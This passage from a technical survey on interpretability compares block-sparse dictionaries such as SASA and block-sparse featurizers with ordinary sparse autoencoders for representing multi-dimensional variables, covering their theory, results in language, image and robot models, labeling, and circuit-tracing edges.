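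For a tiled variable, shuffling the tuning curves within the group would be an even stricter control. The same ten latents change by similar amounts, but each follows another's curve. If the output still moves toward the intended count, then the order of the latents doesn't matter, and the label is wrong about what they represent. The human supernodes for Dallas passed a similar test, because the same latents with shuffled labels never produced Austin. No one seems to have tried this on a continuous variable.

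## Using dictionaries that keep a variable in one unit

All the grouping so far happens after a dictionary has split the variable. A researcher can instead train a dictionary whose units are small subspaces, so that a whole curve fits in one unit. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) does this for language models, and *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) does it for image models, with a nearly identical design. Both keep variables together better than ordinary SAEs do, though not reliably in a single unit. No one seems to have traced a circuit through either.

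### How a block works

A block is a set of $r$ latents that are always active or inactive together. The dictionary approximates an activation as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_{g \in T(\mathbf{x})} \mathbf{D}_g\,\mathbf{z}_g, \qquad \mathbf{z}_g = \mathbf{E}_g\,\mathbf{x}$$

where $\mathbf{D}_g$ holds the block's $r$ decoder directions and $\mathbf{z}_g$, its code, is a list of $r$ numbers. The encoder computes a code for every block and keeps the $k$ longest, which form the set $T(\mathbf{x})$. It sets the rest to zero. There is no ReLU, so the numbers in a code can be negative. With $r = 1$, this is a TopK SAE with signed activations.

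Sparsity now limits the number of active blocks rather than the number of active directions. A block with $r = 2$ can represent a whole circle and counts as only one of the $k$ active blocks, so splitting the circle into narrower pieces would have no advantage.

Dalili and Mahdavi call their version SASA. It minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on each block's size:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\mathbf{x}} \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_g \|\mathbf{D}_g\mathbf{E}_g\|_*$$

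Penalizing the nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$, the sum of a matrix's singular values, shrinks dimensions that a block hardly uses. The researcher therefore sets only an upper limit $r$ on each block's dimension, and training should determine how many dimensions the block uses. This worked only partly in a synthetic test with ten-dimensional blocks, where the penalty lowered the effective dimension of blocks for one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, still above the correct value of 1.

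The block-sparse featurizers (BSFs) of Fel and colleagues come in three variants. The vanilla variant learns its encoder and decoder separately. The Grassmannian variant reuses the decoder as the encoder and keeps the directions within a block perpendicular. The group lasso variant penalizes the total length of the codes instead of fixing $k$.

To choose $r$, Fel and colleagues count the bits needed to record an activation to a given accuracy. Some of those bits identify the active units. In a dictionary the size of Dalili and Mahdavi's, identifying 120 active latents out of 24,576 takes about 1,090 bits, while identifying 20 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 180. Larger blocks also leave less error to record, but they need more numbers per code. For the image model DINOv3, the total bit count was lowest at two to four dimensions with the Grassmannian variant and at one to three with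 the vanilla one. These minima are shallow, and Fel and colleagues trust only the general direction of the result.

They also gave blocks up to 16 dimensions and measured how many dimensions the blocks used. The stable rank was about three, and they conclude that DINOv3's concepts are roughly three-dimensional. But the effective rank, which gives more weight to weak dimensions, was about ten for the same 16-dimensional blocks in two of the three variants. "Three-dimensional" fairly describes where most of the variation lies, but the blocks also use weaker dimensions.

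### How many single directions a feature needs

Dalili and Mahdavi prove a lower bound on the number of directions an ordinary dictionary has to spend on one feature. Suppose the feature occupies $d$ dimensions, its vectors have length $t$, and at most $k$ directions can represent it at a time, with $k < d$. To keep every error below $\varepsilon$, the dictionary needs at least

$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

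directions, where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. Once $k$ reaches $d$, just $d$ directions are enough and the error is zero.

On a circle with one active direction, the exponent is 1. If activations can be negative, each direction covers two opposite sides of the circle, and reaching an error of 10% takes 16 directions, while 1% takes 158. With six dimensions and two active directions, the exponent is 2, so cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many directions.

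The bound doesn't apply to the character count, although that curve also bends through six dimensions, because the proof assumes that the feature fills a patch of the sphere in its $d$-dimensional space, which a thin curve doesn't do. The number of single directions needed to cover a curve grows only in proportion to $t/\varepsilon$, however many dimensions the curve bends through. So the theorem explains why features with many independent dimensions would split badly, but it has much less bearing on single variables.

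In a synthetic experiment by Dalili and Mahdavi, each input was a sum of four features, and the TopK SAE could use 64 latents at once. It spread a 16-dimensional feature over about 32 latents. When they halved the limit to 32, the SAE spread the feature over 647 latents, and the share of variation it explained within the feature's subspace fell from 93% to 47%. The SAE used about eight latents for a four-dimensional feature under both limits.

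An L1 penalty provably rewards extra directions even when a feature already has enough, but the proof doesn't cover TopK training. By another theorem, the best SASA solution puts a feature in exactly one block. This theorem assumes that the feature occurs alone and fills its sphere evenly, whereas real activations mix many features.

### Results in language models

The main experiment compares SASA with three kinds of ordinary SAE on GPT-2. All have 24,576 decoder directions and about 120 active numbers per token. SASA groups its directions into blocks of six. The table gives the best ordinary SAE's result on each measure.

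| Measure | Best ordinary SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Model's predictions preserved | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Absorption, first letters of words | 21.7% | 11.3% |
| Absorption, families such as weekdays | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Identifying the family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Automated label score | 88.4% | 83.2% |

Absorption means that a concept's main units are weak or inactive on some inputs while other units represent it, so less absorption is better. SASA's advantage in absorption depends on the settings. With 60 active numbers instead of 120, an ordinary SAE had slightly less first-letter absorption than SASA (9.1% against 10.7%). The training also differed a little, since only SASA had normalized inputs and a learning-rate warm-up.

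Identifying the family member is the most important task here because it tests position within a block. For example, Dalili and Mahdavi pick a block that detects weekday names and train a classifier to tell from its six numbers which weekday the text mentions. For the ordinary SAEs, the classifier gets up to six latents, each of which must be active on at least half of the family's examples. A latent that responds only to Monday fails this rule, yet six such latents, each for a different day, would identify all seven days perfectly. The result shows that position within a block carries the information, but the comparison excludes latents that each cover a small part of the family.

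In the open model Mistral 7B, 77 latents of a published SAE respond to month names, while only eight SASA blocks do. Inside one of those blocks, the averages for the twelve months form a ring in calendar order. In sentences that call for a month, removing that block's subspace lowered the probability of the model naming one from 86% to 41%. Removing other subspaces of the same size left it at 85% or more. The block matters, but the remaining 41% suggests that the model also represents months elsewhere. Because the experiment removes the whole subspace, it doesn't test whether moving around the ring inside the block turns March into April.

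### Results in image and robot models

In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun first used artificial data with known manifolds. A single block recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in its manifold, while an ordinary SAE recovered 53%, even though the SAE could use its best several latents.

Two other recent designs showed a weakness on the same data. MFA, which describes activations as a mixture of regions, scored 38% because it assumes each activation comes from one region rather than a sum of several. Adding up the regions' contributions raised its score to 88%. Signed codes and selection by block raised SMixAE's score from 71% to 85%. A theorem in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) likewise concerns data on a union of manifolds, an easier case than a sum.

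The closest match to a tiled variable is curve angle in InceptionV1, an older image classifier that has neurons that each detect curves at a particular angle. SAE latents for the same layer also divide up the angles. One BSF block stayed active at every angle and represented the whole range. The path inside the block was more complicated than a circle, with 59% of its variation repeating once per full turn, 18% twice and 12% three times. The twice-per-turn part explains why some of the original neurons respond to two opposite angles.

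*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares three-dimensional blocks with SAEs trained on the same 52 million activations from a robot model. The researchers looked for the smallest set of units that would redirect the robot's arm from one object to another, then tested each set on new scenes. They measured the effect relative to that of replacing the activations completely.

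| What the edit changes | Blocks used | Effect with blocks | Latents used | Effect with latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which object the robot looks for | 2.2 | 84% | 3.5 | 82% |
| Where it sees the objects | 20.4 | 85% | 36.3 | 97% |
| The position it reaches for | 1.0 | 99.7% | 1.0 | 98% |

The blocks are more compact only if one counts units, because each block contains three numbers, so 2.2 blocks contain 6.6 numbers, compared with 3.5 for the latents. The blocks had a clearer advantage in live trials. When asked to put one object in a basket, the robot completed the task with the substituted object in 93% of 60 trials with blocks and 75% of 60 trials with latents.

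### Blocks can also split or merge variables

In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) tested the Grassmannian variant independently of the team that invented it. Their artificial data had 128 features, half straight lines and half curved, with four present at a time. Each block had three dimensions, enough for any one feature.

Some features still split, almost always across two blocks. The two blocks represented nearly perpendicular parts of the manifold, so each contained a flattened version of the whole, whereas SAE latents divide a manifold into stretches. Changing the total number of blocks made no difference, but allowing eight active blocks instead of four split every feature. Which features split changed with the random seed, and every feature stayed in a single block in at least one of ten runs.

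Their remedy allows only the stronger of two blocks to be active on an input when the blocks cover similar directions. If the overlap grows large enough, the block that has been stronger more often permanently takes over the feature. With this change, the share of well-recovered manifolds rose from 77% to 90%. They tested it only on artificial data, and in their own BSFs for real image models, most features were split among several blocks.

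The opposite failure is merging unrelated features into one block. In the artificial data, up to three straight-line features shared a block, because a three-dimensional block has room for them. A mixture of one-, two- and three-dimensional blocks should have prevented this, but all four attempts to train one failed. Features settled in blocks of the wrong size early in training and never moved.

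SASA's examples from language models may include mild cases of merging. One GPT-2 block responds to days, months, years and seasons, and another to sports, championships and awards, with each topic in its own region of the block. A reader could reasonably call the first block "time expressions", but it isn't a single variable the way a character count is.

### Labels for strength and position

Labeling an ordinary latent means explaining one number, but a block's label needs to describe both the length of its code and the code's position. The length usually shows how strongly the concept is present, and the position shows which version of the concept it is.

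For a block that is active at every character count, "line-wrapped text" would be the right description of strength, even though it is a poor label for a single character-count latent. Random negatives would test that description fairly, but near-miss negatives would no longer help, because the block should be active on those too. The character count belongs in the description of position.

The position part of a label can't refer to a block's first or second number. These individual numbers are arbitrary, because rotating the directions within a block, along with the code, changes neither the reconstruction nor the length. Fel and colleagues instead use the principal components of the block's contributions. For a known variable, a simpler choice is the average code at each value, which serves the same purpose as the tuning curves in a group label. The position part can then be scored by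 decoding error, as in group labels. The estimate for a new input is the value whose average code is closest to the input's code, and the score is the error of these estimates on new text. If the strength varies for other reasons, one should first scale the codes to the same length. This score is a proposal. Dalili and Mahdavi's automated label score uses only the length of a block's contribution, so ignoring position wouldn't lower a label's score. They suggest that SASA scored lower because one description has to cover several related meanings. Their member prediction does test position, but it uses a trained classifier rather than a written label.

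A block's strength, or length, may carry the variable. The length of one DINOv3 block, for example, follows the amount of sunlight on an object, at every height of the sun. A plot of the positions can also make a block appear to represent the variable better than it does. For GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi fitted a projection that pushes the twelve monthly averages toward their places on a circle. With six numbers per month, even random codes would account for about 55% of the variation in those places. A fairer test would fit the projection on some months and predict the places of the others.

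### What an edge becomes

In an ordinary attribution graph, an edge is one number. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) deletes every edge below a fixed size, a stricter kind of rule that could remove a tiled variable's edges. A block would have one edge to each target, but that edge would be a vector:

$$\mathbf{u}_{s \to t} = \mathbf{E}_t\,\mathbf{J}\,\mathbf{D}_s\,\mathbf{z}_s$$

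$\mathbf{J}$ is the linear path from source block $s$ to target block $t$ with attention frozen. The product $\mathbf{E}_t\mathbf{J}\mathbf{D}_s$ is an $r \times r$ matrix that replaces the single weight. A large graph of matrices would be unreadable, so someone has to choose how to summarize the matrices.

A natural way to give each edge a single number is to use the component of $\mathbf{u}_{s \to t}$ along the target's code. These components add up to the length of the code, apart from constants and error terms, so they fully account for the target's strength. But they can miss its position. Suppose a two-dimensional block represents the time of day as a 24-hour clock, and its code is $(4, 0)$. Source A contributes $(4, -3)$ and source B contributes $(0, 3)$. A's edge is then 4 and B's is 0, yet removing B would change the code to $(4, -3)$, a rotation of 37 degrees, or about two and a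 half hours on the clock. A second number for the push along the clock face, −3 for A and +3 for B, would capture this effect. A graph of blocks would need at least these two numbers on each edge.

The computation is feasible. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how one backward pass through the model finds all the edges into one target. A six-dimensional block would need six passes for the full matrices, so 20 active blocks would need 120 passes, as many as 120 latents. Computing just the two summary numbers per block reduces this to 40.

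Circuit tracing still lacks a block transcoder. SASA and the BSFs only reconstruct activations, as SAEs do, and *DifFRACT* (2026) notes that SAEs don't support latent-to-latent attribution through an MLP. Jerpelea and Ananthram built a block crosscoder, but they used it to compare two image models. It often put a feature found only in one model in the same block as an unrelated feature of the other, until they reserved separate blocks for each model.

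Existing tools allow two partial steps. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) builds graphs that explain a linear probe's score instead of an output token. The probe could be a direction inside a block, such as the direction of rising temperature, and the graph would then show which ordinary latents increase the represented temperature.

The other step concerns attention, where tiling causes the most trouble. If the character count and the line width each had one six-dimensional block, a single 6 × 6 matrix, $\mathbf{D}_{\text{count}}^\top W\,\mathbf{D}_{\text{width}}$, would replace the 100 pair terms in a head's attention score, and a rotation should be much easier to recognize in it. This needs only a block dictionary for the residual stream, but no one seems to have tried it.

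### When is retraining worth it?

Training a block dictionary takes little compute if the activations are already on disk. For Mistral 7B, computing the activations took about 25 times as long as training SASA on them, and each run needed one GPU. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that blocks could learn from fewer examples than ordinary SAEs, but their bounds don't establish this for simple variables. For a circle in GPT-2 at 10% error and 95% confidence, their bounds guarantee that a block can find the subspace with about 530,000 examples, but show only that an ordinary SAE with 16 directions needs at least about 86. The numbers actually needed may be much closer together.

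The greater loss is that a new block dictionary has none of the resources people have built around existing dictionaries: public labels, matching dictionaries of several sizes, and the transcoders that make circuit graphs possible.

Block size also has no single right value. In GPT-2 with 30 active numbers, reducing the blocks from six dimensions to two cut first-letter absorption from 14.9% to 7.7% but raised absorption for families from 7.9% to 19.3%. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku needs six dimensions, so a three-dimensional block would leave out part of it or split it with a second block. Three dimensions might be enough in most of the open models T-Tech examined.

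Even a block of the right size is a flat subspace, so it can contain a curve without specifying the curve's shape. The same six-dimensional block could contain one variable that follows a curve or six independent variables. Researchers still have to find the curve inside the block and steer along it. In an image generator, Fel and colleagues fitted a flexible grid to the points in a block and moved along it, which produced images of hats and cups of coffee that changed smoothly.

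Jerpelea and Ananthram used their artificial data to compare blocks with grouping an SAE's latents afterwards, giving both methods the same number of parameters. The scores are the average share of each feature's variation that the best unit or group recovers.

| Method | Features occur independently | Features occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Single SAE latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE with later grouping, weaker method | 0.60 | 0.41 |
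| SAE with later grouping, better method | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Blocks | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Later grouping closes most of the gap when features occur independently, but less of it when they tend to occur together, because the grouping methods then merge different features. In real text, topics often occur together. However, the data in this test consist of exactly the low-dimensional features that blocks assume. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks suit language less well than images, and SASA's results are too few to settle whether they do.

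An ordinary SAE with later grouping is enough when someone can name the variable and sweep it, the group's latents reconstruct the curve well, and the question concerns only a few variables. The ten character-count latents meet all three conditions. Later grouping is also the only practical choice for anyone who needs a full attribution graph now. Blocks make more sense when the variables are unknown or numerous, or when the aim is to move a concept through its range. Goodfire, whose researchers developed both approaches, reports clear success with later grouping but doubts that it is the most efficient method.

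Block dictionaries and SAEs can also be used together. The robot study colored the points inside each block by the SAE latent that covers them, and in one block for the robot's gripper, exactly one latent covered each side. With the same comparison in a language model, researchers could use a block dictionary as an index of an existing SAE. Each block would suggest a variable and the latents that may tile it, and those latents would keep their labels and their places in existing graphs. Researchers could then check each suggestion with the five-step sweep.
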